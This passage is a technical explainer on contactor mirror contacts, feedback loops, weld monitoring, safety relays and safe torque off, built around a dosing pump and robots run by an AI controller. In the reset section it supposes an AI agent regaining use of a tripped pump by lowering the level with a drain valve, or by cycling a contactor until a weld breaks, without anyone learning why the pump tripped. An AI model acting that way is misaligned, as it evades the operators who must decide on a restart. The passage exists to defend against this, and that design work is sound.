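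K1 is a contactor, so neither set of rules covers its main contacts. Annex F of IEC 60947-4-1 applies instead, and defines a mirror contact as an auxiliary break contact that cannot be closed at the same time as a main make contact. CENELEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2025), the European version of the current fifth edition, requires tests on new contactors and again after a test of repeated switching. In the check Esser describes, the contactor is artificially welded, and the mirror contact must then withstand a voltage pulse or have a measured gap of at least 0.5 millimetres.

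| | Relay | Contactor relay | Contactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | IEC 61810-3 | IEC 60947-5-1, Annex L | IEC 60947-4-1, Annex F |
| Contacts in the link | Make and break contacts | Auxiliary make and break contacts | Main make contacts and an auxiliary break contact |
| A welded make contact holds the break contact open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A welded break contact holds the make contacts open | Yes | Yes | Not required |
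| Typical place in the dosing pump circuit | Small relay between the monitor and K2's coil | The same | K1 and K2 |

The link works only one way because the parts differ so much in size. A contactor's magnet has to press large contacts together hard enough to carry a motor's current, while the auxiliary contact is small and light. Schneider Electric considers it unwise to call a contactor's contacts "mechanically linked" without explanation, because the term implies that a very small auxiliary contact could hold back a large power contact driven by a powerful electromagnet. Esser's *Mirror Contacts for Highly-Reliable Information Relating to Safety-Related Control Functions* similarly explains that main and auxiliary contacts almost always have separate moving parts, and that the forces on them differ too much for the rule to work both ways.

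Siemens disagrees, at least in its wording, and calls the two kinds of contact "absolutely equal". They are equal when a load contact welds, since both give the correct reading. But Siemens' diagrams show a welded break contact only for relays, not for contactors. Schneider Electric's account is safer to design from.

Some of the confusion comes from marketing. The term "positively driven contacts" comes from German accident-prevention rules for metal presses, where it referred to auxiliary contacts. According to Esser, manufacturers also used it to advertise contactors below about 3 or 4 kilowatts, because these are largely the same devices as contactor relays, and users came to expect the property from contactors of every size. For K1, a designer should check the data sheet for the words "mirror contact" or a reference to Annex F, because "positively driven" alone could mean that the auxiliary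 contacts are linked to one another but not to the main contacts.

### Why a mirror contact is not enough by itself

According to Siemens and Esser, Annex F warns against using mirror contacts as the only safety measure. Esser adds that the annex recommends self-monitoring of the mirror contact's circuit. Both the warning and the recommendation make sense given how mirror contacts work.

A mirror contact only provides information, so stopping the pump after K1 has welded still depends on K2.

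The reading can also fail in the dangerous direction. If the mirror contact itself welds, or a short circuit in the wiring bypasses it, the monitor always receives current and reads "off" even when K1 is closed. Welding is unlikely at a signal current of a few thousandths of an amp, but a wiring fault could briefly send much more through the contact. Fuses help prevent this welding, and Esser gives 10 amps as the largest fuse that protects one of Moeller's auxiliary blocks.

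Self-monitoring relies on a healthy mirror contact opening every time K1 closes. If the monitor detects a start command to K1 but the reading stays "off", either K1 has not closed or the reading is wrong. This check happens once a minute if the pump doses once a minute, but only once a month if the pump runs for a month without stopping. A mirror contact that sticks at the start of a long stop goes unnoticed until the next start.

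Dirt is a more common problem than welding and usually a safer one. Auxiliary contacts are light, and at low voltages and currents a thin layer of dirt can stop them conducting, so the monitor reads "not off" when K1 has opened properly. Esser found that much of the dirt gets in during installation, when people drill near open control panels or blow them out with compressed air, which drives fine dust into the switches. The choice of contact affects how many of these false alarms the monitor raises. Moeller addressed the problem with an auxiliary block that has several contact points in parallel, for which Esser gives a failure rate below one in 100 million operations at 17 volts and 5.4 milliamps.

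Parallel contact points have a drawback that Esser does not discuss. The signal gets through if any one of them conducts, so a single welded point could hold the reading at "off". The check at each start is therefore just as necessary with this kind of block.

### Why only one of the two readings is conclusive

Under Annex F, the mirror contact is guaranteed to be open if any main contact is closed. A closed mirror contact therefore proves that every main contact is open, but an open mirror contact does not prove that any main contact is closed.

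The invented contactor shows the mechanical reason. Its mirror contact opens when the carrier has moved 1.5 millimetres, the main contacts touch at 4 millimetres, and they reach full pressure at 6 millimetres. An open mirror contact therefore fits several conditions:

| Carrier position | Mirror contact | Main contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 mm | Closed | Open |
| 1.5 to 4 mm | Open | Open, but with a shrinking gap |
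| 4 to 6 mm | Open | Touching, without full pressure |
| 6 mm | Open | Fully closed |

A designer can't remove this uncertainty by making the mirror contact open later. It has to open early so that it stays open when a weld lets the carrier move part of the way back. Otherwise it could close while a main contact is still welded, and a closed reading would no longer be trustworthy.

According to Esser, the mirror contacts must be open when a main contact is closed. Esser calls it "very probable" that an auxiliary make contact agrees with the main contacts, but no standard guarantees this. Rockwell Automation describes its mirror contacts less carefully, advertising that they reliably indicate "the open or closed status of the main power poles".

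The monitor has to confirm that the feed pump is off, so the conclusive reading is the one it needs. Schaltbau describes another good use, in a test station for electric vehicle inverters that works at up to 1,000 volts and 1,000 amps. The test chamber door stays locked until the feedback circuit shows that all the contactors have returned to rest, so a mirror contact that is open for any reason keeps the door locked.

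The coolant pump is different because its safe state is running. Its mirror contact can prove that the pump has no power through that contactor, which is a useful alarm, but it can't prove that the pump has started, because that takes a reading of the coolant flow.

### Tilted contact bridges

Each pole of a typical contactor has a contact bridge, a moving piece of metal that spans two fixed contacts. A weld at one pole can tilt the moving assembly, so that one side stays against the fixed contacts while the other drops back. Schaltbau describes this in a three-pole contactor, where the remaining main contacts open only part of the way. Even then, the mirror contact must be open by at least 0.5 millimetres.

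This is harder to achieve in a large contactor, because the assembly is wider and the auxiliary contacts are often mounted on its sides. Suppose the pole on the far right welds, stopping the right side of the carrier at 4 millimetres while the left side returns to 1 millimetre. If both auxiliary contacts change over at 1.5 millimetres, the right one correctly stays open but the left one closes, and a monitor connected only to the left one would read "off".

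Esser recommends wiring a left and a right auxiliary contact in series on such contactors, so that the signal gets through only when both are closed. In the example, the right contact would block it. In Esser's list of Moeller products, two of the larger contactors needed the series connection, while the smaller ones met the requirement with a single contact. On contactors with both inner and outer auxiliary blocks on their sides, the inner ones were the right choice.

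The series connection makes false alarms slightly more likely, because dirt on either contact is enough to interrupt the signal. This is worth accepting on a large contactor, but a dosing pump delivering 10 litres an hour needs only a small one, so a single mirror contact should be enough for K1.

### Arcing at partly open contacts

Contacts that are nearly closed can do more damage than contacts that are clearly open or clearly closed. Schaltbau describes a typical sequence that starts with dust or dirt between the main contacts:

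1. As the contactor closes, the gap shrinks until a spark jumps across it and starts an arc.
2. The arc usually burns the dirt away and goes out when the contacts meet, but it can also melt some of the contact metal.
3. The melted metal fuses on one side of the bridge, and the bridge tilts.
4. The other side can no longer open or close fully, and an arc burns across its small gap.
5. If nothing interrupts the current, the arc continues until the contactor burns out.

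The mirror contact is open the whole time. If K1 has received a stop command, the monitor detects the fault because it expects an "off" reading and does not get one. But when K1 receives a start command, and while the pump is running, the monitor expects the mirror contact to be open, so it does not detect the arc.

Like dirt, a weak control supply, which Sprecher + Schuh lists among the causes of welding, could leave the carrier between 4 and 6 millimetres, with the main contacts touching too lightly. The contacts would then heat up while the reading remained normal.

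The danger is greatest with direct current, as in Schaltbau's test station, because direct current doesn't regularly fall to zero. Alternating current on a 50-hertz supply does so a hundred times a second, and an arc can go out each time. A small pump on an alternating supply is more likely to end up with a damaged contactor that welds later, and the mirror contact would reveal that weld at the next stop.

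### Separate contacts for "fully open" and "fully closed"

Railway engineers have dealt with the uncertain middle range by using two auxiliary contacts. As Schaltbau explains, the railway standard EN 60077-2 defines a break contact that signals "well open" and a make contact that signals "well closed". Each closes only near its own end of the movement, so the combination shows where the contactor is:

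| "Well open" contact | "Well closed" contact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | The main contacts are fully open |
| Open | Closed | The main contacts are fully closed |
| Open | Open | The contactor is between the two positions, or a signal wire has broken |
| Closed | Closed | One of the auxiliary contacts or its wiring has failed |

Both contacts are briefly open during every normal operation, so the monitor has to ignore this combination, probably for tens of milliseconds. If it lasts longer, the contactor has stuck partway or the circuit has failed, and the monitor can act before an arc has burnt for long.

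Schaltbau calls this arrangement clearly superior to mirror contacts. The company sells to the railway industry, but its argument is sound as far as it goes, because two contacts can distinguish positions that one cannot. The pair still depends on the mechanism linking the auxiliary contacts to the main contacts. If a weld let the armature return while a main contact stayed shut, a "well open" contact driven by that armature could wrongly indicate that the main contact was open, as any other auxiliary contact could. A designer who uses the railway arrangement should check that the "well open" contact also passes the mirror contact test.

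For the dosing pump, K1 and K2 each need a mirror contact, because either could weld. Siemens sells contactors with the auxiliary block permanently mounted at the factory, which avoids fitting errors and prevents anyone from pushing the contactor closed by hand. A "well closed" contact would add little on the feed pump, where a failure to start is not dangerous. It would be more useful on the coolant pump's contactor, where it could warn of a bad connection before the pump lost power.

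## Wiring the reading so that a stuck switch stops the machine

K1 and K2 each have a mirror contact, but a reading doesn't stop a pump until a circuit acts on it. According to Avnet's *How can relays keep your electronic systems safe?*, linked contacts in general provide a basis for safety, but the improvement comes from building them into a feedback loop. This loop carries the state of the monitoring contacts back to the monitor and blocks a restart if the state is wrong.

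### The circuit

The main part of the dosing pump's monitor is a safety relay, a device that evaluates safety inputs and feedback and cuts power through redundant outputs. These outputs are usually the contacts of two internal relays in series, so either one can cut the power. The connections are as follows:

- **Motor:** the supply passes through K1, then K2, then the motor. Any bypass around K1 rejoins the line before K2.
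- **K1's coil:** a PLC output feeds it, so the AI controller can switch K1 whenever it likes.
- **K2's coil:** it gets its 24 volts only through the output contacts of the safety relay. No PLC output connects to it.
- **Level switch:** a float in the reactor holds a contact closed while the level is normal and opens it when the level is too high. Its wires run straight to the safety relay, and a broken wire has the same effect as a high level.
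- **Feedback loop:** a wire runs from the 24-volt supply through K1's mirror contact, K2's mirror contact and a reset button to the safety relay. Current flows only if both contactors are open and someone presses the button.

To put the pump into service, an operator presses the reset button. If the current arrives, the safety relay closes K2, which then stays closed for weeks while K1 starts and stops the pump. If either contactor has stuck, no current arrives and K2 stays open. Siemens says this arrangement is meant to prevent "switching on a fault".

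A flow meter can trip the same safety relay, and another output can release the spring-closed shut-off valve in the dosing line. The level switch alone is enough to explain how the circuit behaves.

### What happens when K1 welds

Suppose the level switch in the same one-square-metre reactor, with the same 10-litre-an-hour pump, sits 20 millimetres above the level at the end of a normal dose. The agent has no other dose planned until the afternoon, and nothing leaves the reactor in the meantime.

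| Time | Event | K1's coil | K1's main contacts | K2 | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The AI agent starts a one-minute dose, and K1 welds as it closes | On | Closed | Closed | Running |
| 09:01 | The agent commands a stop, but the weld holds | Off | Closed | Closed | Running |
| 09:01 to 11:01 | The pump adds another 20 litres while the screen reads STOPPED | Off | Closed | Closed | Running |
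| 11:01 | The level switch opens, and the safety relay opens K2 | Off | Closed | Open | Stopped |
| 11:30 | An operator, having lowered the level, presses reset, and K2 stays open | Off | Closed | Open | Stopped |

At 11:30 the level switch has closed again and K2's mirror contact is closed, so only K1's open mirror contact is blocking the reset. Without the feedback loop, the safety relay would close K2, and the pump would start at once without a command, because K1's main contacts are already closed.

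Every part of the monitor worked as designed, and the reactor still received 20 litres too much. Some reactions would tolerate the excess, but a fast one could run away before the liquid reached the level switch, and refusing a reset after that would not prevent the runaway.

### Why the weld stayed hidden for two hours

The position of K1's mirror contact could have revealed the weld from 09:01, but the safety relay was not using it. K2's mirror contact is open whenever K2 is closed, so the feedback loop carries no current from when the pump enters service until the next trip. The safety relay has to ignore the loop during that time, or it would trip immediately after every reset. This kind of restart check therefore cannot detect a weld in K1 between one reset and the next.

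This weakness is minor on many machines because they are reset often. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) give the example of a guard door in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute. Opening the door releases two contactors in series, and the machine can restart only if both have dropped out. They assume the door is opened once an hour for 16 hours a day, or 5,840 times a year, and on that basis credit the check with detecting 99% of the contactors' dangerous failures.

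The dosing pump has no guard door, so its safety relay might go a month without a reset. At one dose a minute, the AI controller would switch K1 about 43,000 times in that month. A designer who copied the 99% figure from the guard-door example would be relying on a check that rarely happens.

A restart check can also miss a tack weld. If a knock had broken K1's weld at 11:15, K1 would have opened, the loop would have been complete at 11:30, and the safety relay would have accepted the reset. The operator would have had an overfilled reactor and a contactor that appeared healthy.

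### Comparing the coil with the mirror contact

To catch the weld at 09:01, the monitor must continuously track whether K1 should be open. This is easy when a safety controller switches the contactors itself. In an ABB example program for a machine with two-hand control, the safety controller monitors the initial and operational states of its two contactors and blocks the output if it detects an error. But the PLC switches K1, so the monitor must use the voltage across K1's coil to determine whether K1 should be open.

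| K1's coil voltage | K1's mirror contact | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Closed | K1 is open | None |
| On | Open | K1 has closed or is closing | None |
| Off | Open | K1 has welded or jammed, or a feedback wire has broken | Open K2 |
| On | Closed | K1 has failed to close, or the mirror contact is giving a false reading | Open K2 and investigate |

A designer can build the check in the third row from one extra relay, K3, with its coil in parallel with K1's coil. K3's make contact and K1's mirror contact are in parallel with each other, and a small current reaches the monitor through whichever of them is closed:

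1. While K1's coil has voltage, K3 is energised too, and the current flows through K3's make contact.
2. When the coil loses its voltage, K3 lets go and its make contact opens. A healthy K1 also drops out, and the current flows through K1's mirror contact.
3. If K1 has welded, both contacts are open and the current stops. A timer waits briefly in case K1 is only slow, and then the safety relay opens K2.

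K3's make contact could also weld shut and keep the current flowing permanently. K3 therefore needs linked contacts, with its break contact in the feedback loop so that a weld prevents the safety relay from resetting the next time. The case in the fourth row of the table requires more contacts or a safety controller that reads both signals.

After such a trip, K2 stays open until someone resets it manually, even if the weld later breaks. The trip therefore leaves evidence of a temporary weld that a restart check would have missed.

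#### How long to wait

Without the timer, the monitor would trip every time the pump stopped, because a healthy contactor briefly looks like a welded one. The coil loses its voltage almost at once, but the spring takes tens of milliseconds to bring the armature back, and a diode across the coil (a common way to suppress voltage spikes) can slow the release considerably.

Eaton (2023) describes a commercial device, the CMD contactor monitoring relay, which makes the same comparison with a delay of 100 milliseconds, give or take 20%. At 10 litres an hour, the dosing pump would deliver about a third of a millilitre during the longest of these delays. Even a one-second delay would release less than 3 millilitres, compared with 20 litres in the timeline, so the designer can set a generous delay to avoid false trips. A machine with a fast blade or press could tolerate much less delay, and Hauke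 and colleagues warn designers to account for the extra response time.

The delay has to be shorter than the pauses between doses, though. If the AI controller switched K1 back on after 80 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond timer would restart at each pause and never finish. An agent could produce this pattern just by trying to smooth the flow, and rapid switching also makes welding more likely. A hardware timer that holds K1 off for at least a second after each stop would solve both problems.

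#### Why the comparison needs the measured voltage

The monitor could compare the mirror contact with a command that the PLC reports over the network. This would be cheaper, but the comparison would depend on the software that the monitor is supposed to check. If K1 had welded and the PLC still reported "run", the report would match the open mirror contact and the monitor would do nothing. A late report would cause a false trip at a normal stop.

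The voltage at the coil terminals is much harder for software to misrepresent, because the AI controller can change it only by energising or releasing K1. K3 should release at a higher voltage than K1, so that a few volts left on the wire can't hold K3 in and hide a weld. If the supply sags far enough to release K3 but not K1, the monitor trips, which is inconvenient but safe.

Comparing K1's state with its coil voltage detects only faults in K1 itself. If the PLC's output transistor fails and keeps feeding the coil after the agent has commanded a stop, K1 is closed and its coil has voltage, so the two readings agree and the monitor detects no mismatch. A comparison with the software command would catch this fault. The voltage is still the better choice because the comparison then works whatever state the software is in. The level switch, or a faster flow or temperature trip, has to deal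 with a coil that stays energised when it shouldn't.

### Why detection needs a second way to disconnect

If the designer had fitted the comparison but left out K2, the monitor would have detected the weld at 09:01 within a fraction of a second. But it could only have responded by removing a coil voltage that was already absent, which would have had no effect. The interlock on the lifeboat winch failed for the same reason.

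Hauke and colleagues call detecting a dangerous failure "only the beginning". A circuit with a single switch and a test needs a second shut-off element, because the test may show that the switch itself has failed. They accept a warning alone only where the risk is low and the circuit cannot reach the safe state, for example because the contacts in the final switch have welded. A warning alone is not enough where a runaway reaction is possible, because that risk is not low.

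A warning also works only if someone acts on it. Hauke and colleagues prefer automatic shut-off because experience shows that people often don't carry out the necessary steps properly, whether from idleness, pressure of work or poor information. An operator who gets an alarm that K1 has welded has a reason to wait if the agent also reports that the pump is off.

#### A second contactor or a circuit-breaker

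K2 can be a circuit-breaker instead of a contactor. Many motor circuits already contain one to interrupt short circuits, and the CMD uses it as the second means of disconnection. The breaker has an undervoltage release, a device that trips it when a holding voltage disappears. If K1's coil has no voltage but its mirror contact stays open, the CMD removes the holding voltage and the breaker trips, cutting power to the motor. The breaker can't be closed again until the holding voltage returns.

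*Contactor weld monitor makes redundancy redundant*, a trade news item about the device, explains that the monitor is attractive because a second contactor in series is costly when the contactors are large.

According to the same news item, the manufacturer Moeller suggested that one contactor and a CMD could replace the pair. This would save little on a dosing pump, whose contactors are cheap.

| | Second contactor | Backup circuit-breaker |
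|---|---|---|
| Operations before 10% of units fail dangerously, in examples by Hauke and colleagues | 1,300,000 | 10,000 |
| How to check that it opens | Automatically, with its mirror contact, each time it switches | With a test button, which Eaton wants someone to press at least once a year |
| Short circuit in the motor cable | The surge could weld it together with K1 | Built to interrupt the surge |
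| Closing it again | Reset button on the safety relay | Someone operates the breaker by hand, unless it has a motor drive |

The breaker wears out too quickly for everyday stops, but it would last as a backup that trips a few times a year. Its resistance to short circuits is an advantage because two contactors in series carry the same surge.

Estimates of the breaker arrangement's reliability differ. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions from performance level a to e, with e the most reliable. Eaton gives level d for circuits with the CMD, while Hauke and colleagues calculate level e for a very similar one. They differ partly because Eaton assumes that checks detect 90% of the CMD's dangerous failures and 60% of the undervoltage release's, whereas Hauke and colleagues assume 99% for the monitoring device and 90% for the breaker. Eaton's figures are the more cautious choice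 for a plant that can't be sure its staff will do the yearly test.

For the dosing pump, a second contactor, K2, is the better choice, with an ordinary circuit-breaker upstream for short circuits. The safety relay can then open K2 when the level is high or the first contactor has welded. It can also check K2 at every reset, although K2 switches too rarely for that check to be sufficient. The designer should not simply connect a CMD to K2, because Eaton limits its use to combinations of its own listed contactors and breakers.

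### Who may press reset

After a trip, K2 should stay open until a person decides that the pump can safely run again. According to the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, ISO 13849-1 requires that an operator reset the circuit intentionally, using a separate, manually operated device, and that the reset not set anything moving by itself. The reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, so a jammed or taped-down button can't keep resetting the circuit.

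Many safety relays also offer an automatic reset. Omron's glossary entry *feedback/reset input* explains that the output still cannot switch on without the feedback signal, so a welded K1 would block an automatic reset too. But the feedback loop can only detect a stuck contactor. If the AI agent had overfilled the reactor by misjudging the dose, both contactors would be working and the loop would be complete as soon as K1 was off. An agent that also controls the drain valve could then lower the level until the level switch closed and the relay reset. It would regain use of the pump without access to the reset button, and without anyone finding out why the pump had tripped.

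Giving the agent a reset command would cause the same problem more directly. A trip may mean that the agent's picture of the reactor is wrong, and the agent would use that same picture to decide whether to resume. The agent could also defeat the weld protection by switching K1 on and off until a tack weld broke. The next reset would then succeed, and the pump would go back into service on damaged contacts.

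The reset button should therefore connect directly to the safety relay, with no PLC output in parallel and no network command that does the same job. In a programmable safety controller, the reset is a variable in a program, so the designer has to trace that variable back to a physical button. Signals from ordinary control software can legitimately enter a safety program, as in ABB's example, which feeds one into the block that handles the two-hand control. The same kind of connection on a reset input would give the AI controller control over restarting.

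A manual button is of limited use if the operator presses it because the agent recommends it. Lamps on the panel, wired to the contactors and the level switch, would let the operator see what had tripped without relying on the agent's summary. The operator should also find out why it tripped before pressing the button.

In IDEC's emergency-stop sequence, resetting the switch doesn't start the motor; someone then has to press start. On the dosing pump, the agent issues the start command and could do so a few milliseconds after K2 closes. Anyone working on the pump should therefore isolate and lock off its supply, and the operator should treat pressing reset as returning control of the pump to the agent.

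The agent can safely have the power to stop the machine. In another of Hauke and colleagues' examples, an ordinary PLC can release both contactors independently of the safety module, but it cannot energise them on its own. On the dosing pump, a PLC contact in series with the level switch would let the agent trip the safety relay and open K2 if it noticed an unexplained temperature rise. A faulty agent could stop production this way, but it could not restart the pump.

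## Monitoring actuators that are switched by transistors

K1 can only start or stop the dosing pump. Suppose the plant replaces K1 with a variable-speed drive, so that the AI agent sets a pump speed instead of pulsing the motor on and off. The drive controls the motor with power transistors, as do the drives in most robot joints. Transistors often fail short-circuited, which makes them conduct all the time, like a welded contact. They have no moving parts, so a designer can't link a monitoring contact to them.

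In a simple circuit, a shorted transistor is as dangerous as a welded contact. If a single transistor switches a heater and then shorts, the heater stays on regardless of what the controller commands. A shorted transistor has a different effect in drives for pumps and robot joints, because their motors need a constantly changing pattern of currents to keep turning.

### How a drive makes torque

Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, describe the most common kind of variable-speed drive. It turns mains power into torque in five steps:

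1. A rectifier converts the alternating current from the mains into direct current.
2. A capacitor smooths the direct current and stores some energy.
3. Six power transistors connect the capacitor to the motor's three wires. Each wire has an upper transistor, which connects it to the positive side, and a lower one, which connects it to the negative side.
4. A microprocessor switches the six transistors on and off in a precise pattern, typically thousands of times a second.
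5. The resulting currents create a rotating magnetic field in the motor, which turns the rotor.

A battery-powered robot doesn't need the rectifier, but the other steps are the same.

If one transistor shorts while the motor is running, the other transistor on the same wire soon switches on, and together they short-circuit the capacitor. Fuses blow or more transistors fail, and the drive stops working. If a transistor stops conducting instead, the motor loses some or all of its torque. Both failures are safe for the feed pump. Werner and colleagues also rule out interference or damaged transistors producing a working switching pattern by chance, because the pattern is too complex.

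The more dangerous faults are in the signals that command the microprocessor. A fault in these signals, or a wrong command from the AI controller, can make the microprocessor generate a valid pattern at the wrong time, so that the motor starts unexpectedly or speeds up. The monitor therefore needs a way to keep the pattern from reaching the transistors.

### How safe torque off works

Safe torque off (STO) is a drive function that stops the power transistors from producing torque without disconnecting the supply. In many drives, the pulses from the microprocessor reach the transistors through optocouplers, which pass a signal as light. An optocoupler passes nothing without a supply voltage, so the drive can block the pulses by removing that voltage.

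Werner and colleagues show a two-channel version. One channel powers the optocouplers for the three upper transistors, and the other powers those for the three lower ones. Current has to enter the motor through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one, so blocking either group removes the torque, even if the microprocessor keeps generating pulses and the AI agent keeps requesting full speed.

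On the dosing pump, the monitor would switch the drive's two STO inputs instead of K2's coil. Commanding zero speed is not a substitute, because it leaves the transistors active and a control fault could restart the pump.

Older and simpler drives may have only an ordinary enable input, which acts through the microprocessor. Werner and colleagues say that this single channel can reach performance level b at most. A contactor in the drive's supply can provide a second channel.

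### Test pulses and feedback instead of a linked contact

A drive may run for months without a safety stop, and either channel could fail in that time. Test pulses check the wiring between the monitor and the drive:

1. A safety controller with transistor outputs normally holds both STO inputs at 24 volts.
2. At regular intervals, it switches one output off for a moment, often less than a millisecond, and measures the voltage on that wire. It does the same with the other output at a different time.
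3. If the voltage doesn't fall, something else is feeding the wire. The wire may be touching a 24-volt supply or the wire of the other channel.
4. The controller then switches both outputs off for good. If the fault affects only one wire, the other channel still removes the torque.

The outputs have to pulse off at different times so that the monitor can detect whether their wires are touching. If the outputs switched off together, both wires would lose their voltage whether or not they were touching. The drive's inputs ignore these brief interruptions, so the motor keeps running.

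Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* explains that a damaged cable could connect both channels to an outside voltage, and then neither channel could stop the motor. The company requires protected cables if such faults are possible and the upstream equipment can't detect them. This requirement would apply to a safety relay with ordinary contact outputs, which can't send test pulses.

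The drive ignores the pulses, so they don't show whether its blocking circuits work. Some drives check these circuits internally. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes a drive that locks off if its two channels differ and stays off until someone switches its 24-volt supply off and on again.

Other drives send feedback signals that show the state of each channel, and an external device has to compare these signals with what the monitor requested. Werner and colleagues allow the machine's existing PLC to do this. But on the dosing pump, the PLC is part of the AI controller, so the monitor should make the comparison.

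Some channels can only be tested by stopping the machine. Werner and colleagues give the longest acceptable intervals between these tests from the drive standard IEC 61800-5-2, ranging from a year to a day depending on the required reliability. The control system must request the test automatically, not rely on an operator to remember it, and must prevent further operation if the test is overdue. A feed pump can easily pause for a second, so its monitor could test each channel daily.

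Safe torque off (STO) feedback is weaker evidence than a closed mirror contact, because it shows only that the drive has blocked the pulses to the transistors. It would look normal even if some of the transistors had shorted. To confirm that the pump has stopped, the monitor needs a reading from downstream of the transistors, such as motor current, shaft rotation or flow.

### What safe torque off cannot prevent

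The supply stays connected during STO, so the motor terminals may still carry a dangerous voltage. Anyone working on the wiring needs a lockable isolating switch. Werner and colleagues add that contactors, like STO, are generally unsuitable for this isolation.

STO doesn't brake the motor either, so a spinning motor coasts to a stop, and a suspended load can fall unless a mechanical brake holds it.

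ABB warns that a drive can't detect changes in its STO circuit while its control unit has no power. If both channels are closed and a continuous start signal is present when power returns, the drive may start without a new command. An AI controller that kept its start signal on during a power cut could restart the pump this way. The monitor should therefore hold STO active after a power cut until an operator resets it.

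#### The jerk from two shorted transistors

STO also can't stop current through transistors that have already shorted. If an upper transistor on one motor wire and a lower transistor on another both short, direct current flows through the motor and creates a magnetic field that points in a fixed direction. Yaskawa's *V1000 Quick Start Guide* explains that this produces no torque in an induction motor. In a permanent-magnet motor, the usual type in robot joints, the rotor turns until its magnets line up with the field, then stops.

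The rotor can turn by up to half of one magnetic cycle. A motor with *p* pairs of magnetic poles goes through *p* cycles in each full turn, so the largest jerk is:

maximum jerk = 180° ÷ *p*

An ABB drive manual gives the same formula in its chapter *The Safe torque off function*. For synchronous reluctance motors, which have no magnets in the rotor, it gives half that angle. Werner and colleagues write "180° per pole pair", which is easy to misread as a multiplication, giving 720° instead of 45° for a motor with 4 pole pairs.

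A gearbox reduces the movement. With 4 pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, the motor turns by up to 45° and the joint by up to 0.45°, which would move the end of a one-metre arm by up to about 8 millimetres. Some legged robots use much lower gear ratios, and at 10:1 the same fault would move the end of the arm by up to about 79 millimetres.

Whether this matters depends on the machine. Werner and colleagues give the example of a milling machine whose operator clamps the tool by hand, where even a small movement could injure fingers. They recommend an additional brake in such cases.

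The jerk requires two particular faults at once, so it should be rare. But a single short can go unnoticed while STO is active, because the other transistor on the same wire is off and no current flows. The short would normally show up at the next start, when the fuses blow. The longer a robot waits under STO with someone's hand in the way, the more time a second transistor has to fail. A power surge could also destroy several transistors together.

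### Choosing between contacts and transistors

| | Contactor with mirror contact | Drive with safe torque off |
|---|---|---|
| Time to remove torque | Tens of milliseconds | Less than 1 millisecond in Yaskawa's drive |
| Wear | Contacts erode and can weld | No contacts to wear, though heat ages the transistors |
| Effect of a switch that fails closed | The motor can keep running | One short usually stops the drive; two can cause a jerk |
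| Evidence that it worked | Mechanically guaranteed reading of the main contacts | Electronic report that the drive has blocked the pulses |
| Restarting | A drive with a contactor in its supply must recharge its capacitor | Almost immediate |
| Checking the design | An engineer can trace the circuit | Depends largely on the manufacturer's data |

Cutting power quickly matters much more for a robot than for the pump, which delivers only a fraction of a millilitre while a contactor opens. A robot hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 100 millimetres if the contactor takes 50 milliseconds to open, but only 2 millimetres if power is cut in one millisecond. In both cases, the hand then travels further before it stops.

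Frequent stopping is another reason to use STO. Werner and colleagues note that drives, especially older ones, can draw a large surge when a contactor reconnects them, which wears out the contactor's contacts early. They add that integrated functions need less wiring and fewer parts.

A contactor between the drive and the motor can interrupt the current through two shorted transistors, which STO can't do. A contactor on the supply side is less effective, because the capacitor may still hold enough energy to jerk the motor. A machine that needs protection from the jerk can use STO and a motor contactor together. If the drive blocks the pulses before the contactor opens, little current is left to form an arc, and the contacts should last much longer.

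The two contactors still suit an on-off dosing pump, because they are cheap and their readings are easy to check. If the plant already needs a variable-speed drive, the drive's STO function is a better choice, with the flow meter kept as separate evidence. A robot arm with six or seven joints would need a contactor for each motor to get the same selective control, so STO is the practical choice.

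### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Werner and colleagues assume in their example circuits that a motor without torque is safe. As with the coolant pump, this assumption fails for a humanoid robot that balances on two legs, because its motors constantly correct its posture. Without torque, its joints give way and it falls.

If a 60-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. The fall probably takes about a second, so a person standing closer to the robot's feet than the robot is tall might not get away in time.

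In a better stop, the robot would first stop its arms while its legs kept balancing, then lower itself into a posture that is stable without power, and finally activate STO. This resembles safe stop 1, a standard drive function in which the drive brakes the motor before removing torque.

Werner and colleagues distinguish two versions of safe stop 1 in use. One waits for a fixed time before activating STO, so if the braking has failed, the motor can keep running or even speed up during the delay. The other monitors the deceleration and activates STO as soon as it departs from the expected curve. Werner and colleagues consider the monitored version essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum can weigh tonnes and could break loose.

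Even the monitored version doesn't solve the problem for a humanoid, because it still removes the torque if a stop fails. A humanoid needs its motors, sensors and balance software to work until it is on the floor. If the monitor has tripped because the balance software is faulty, it can only leave that software in control or let the robot fall.

A second, simpler controller that could only make the robot crouch would help, but it would need working drives. In 2019, Werner and colleagues knew of no drive with duplicate control and power sections to keep a motor running after a fault. Until designers can guarantee a controlled descent, the dependable protection is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't hit them if it falls.

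#### Standards for balancing robots

No published ISO safety standard covers balancing robots in industry. In its 2025 proposal for one, ISO explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218) doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial environments.

Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use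 the robots. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

The new edition of ISO 13482, which covers service robots, was a final draft in ISO's approval phase in June 2026. It will replace the 2014 edition.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a draft guideline that China's industry ministry published in August. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that in December the ministry opened a consultation, which runs until December 9, on proposals for mandatory national standards, including electrical and mechanical safety requirements for humanoids. The standards have yet to be written, so designers can't use them yet.

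#### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

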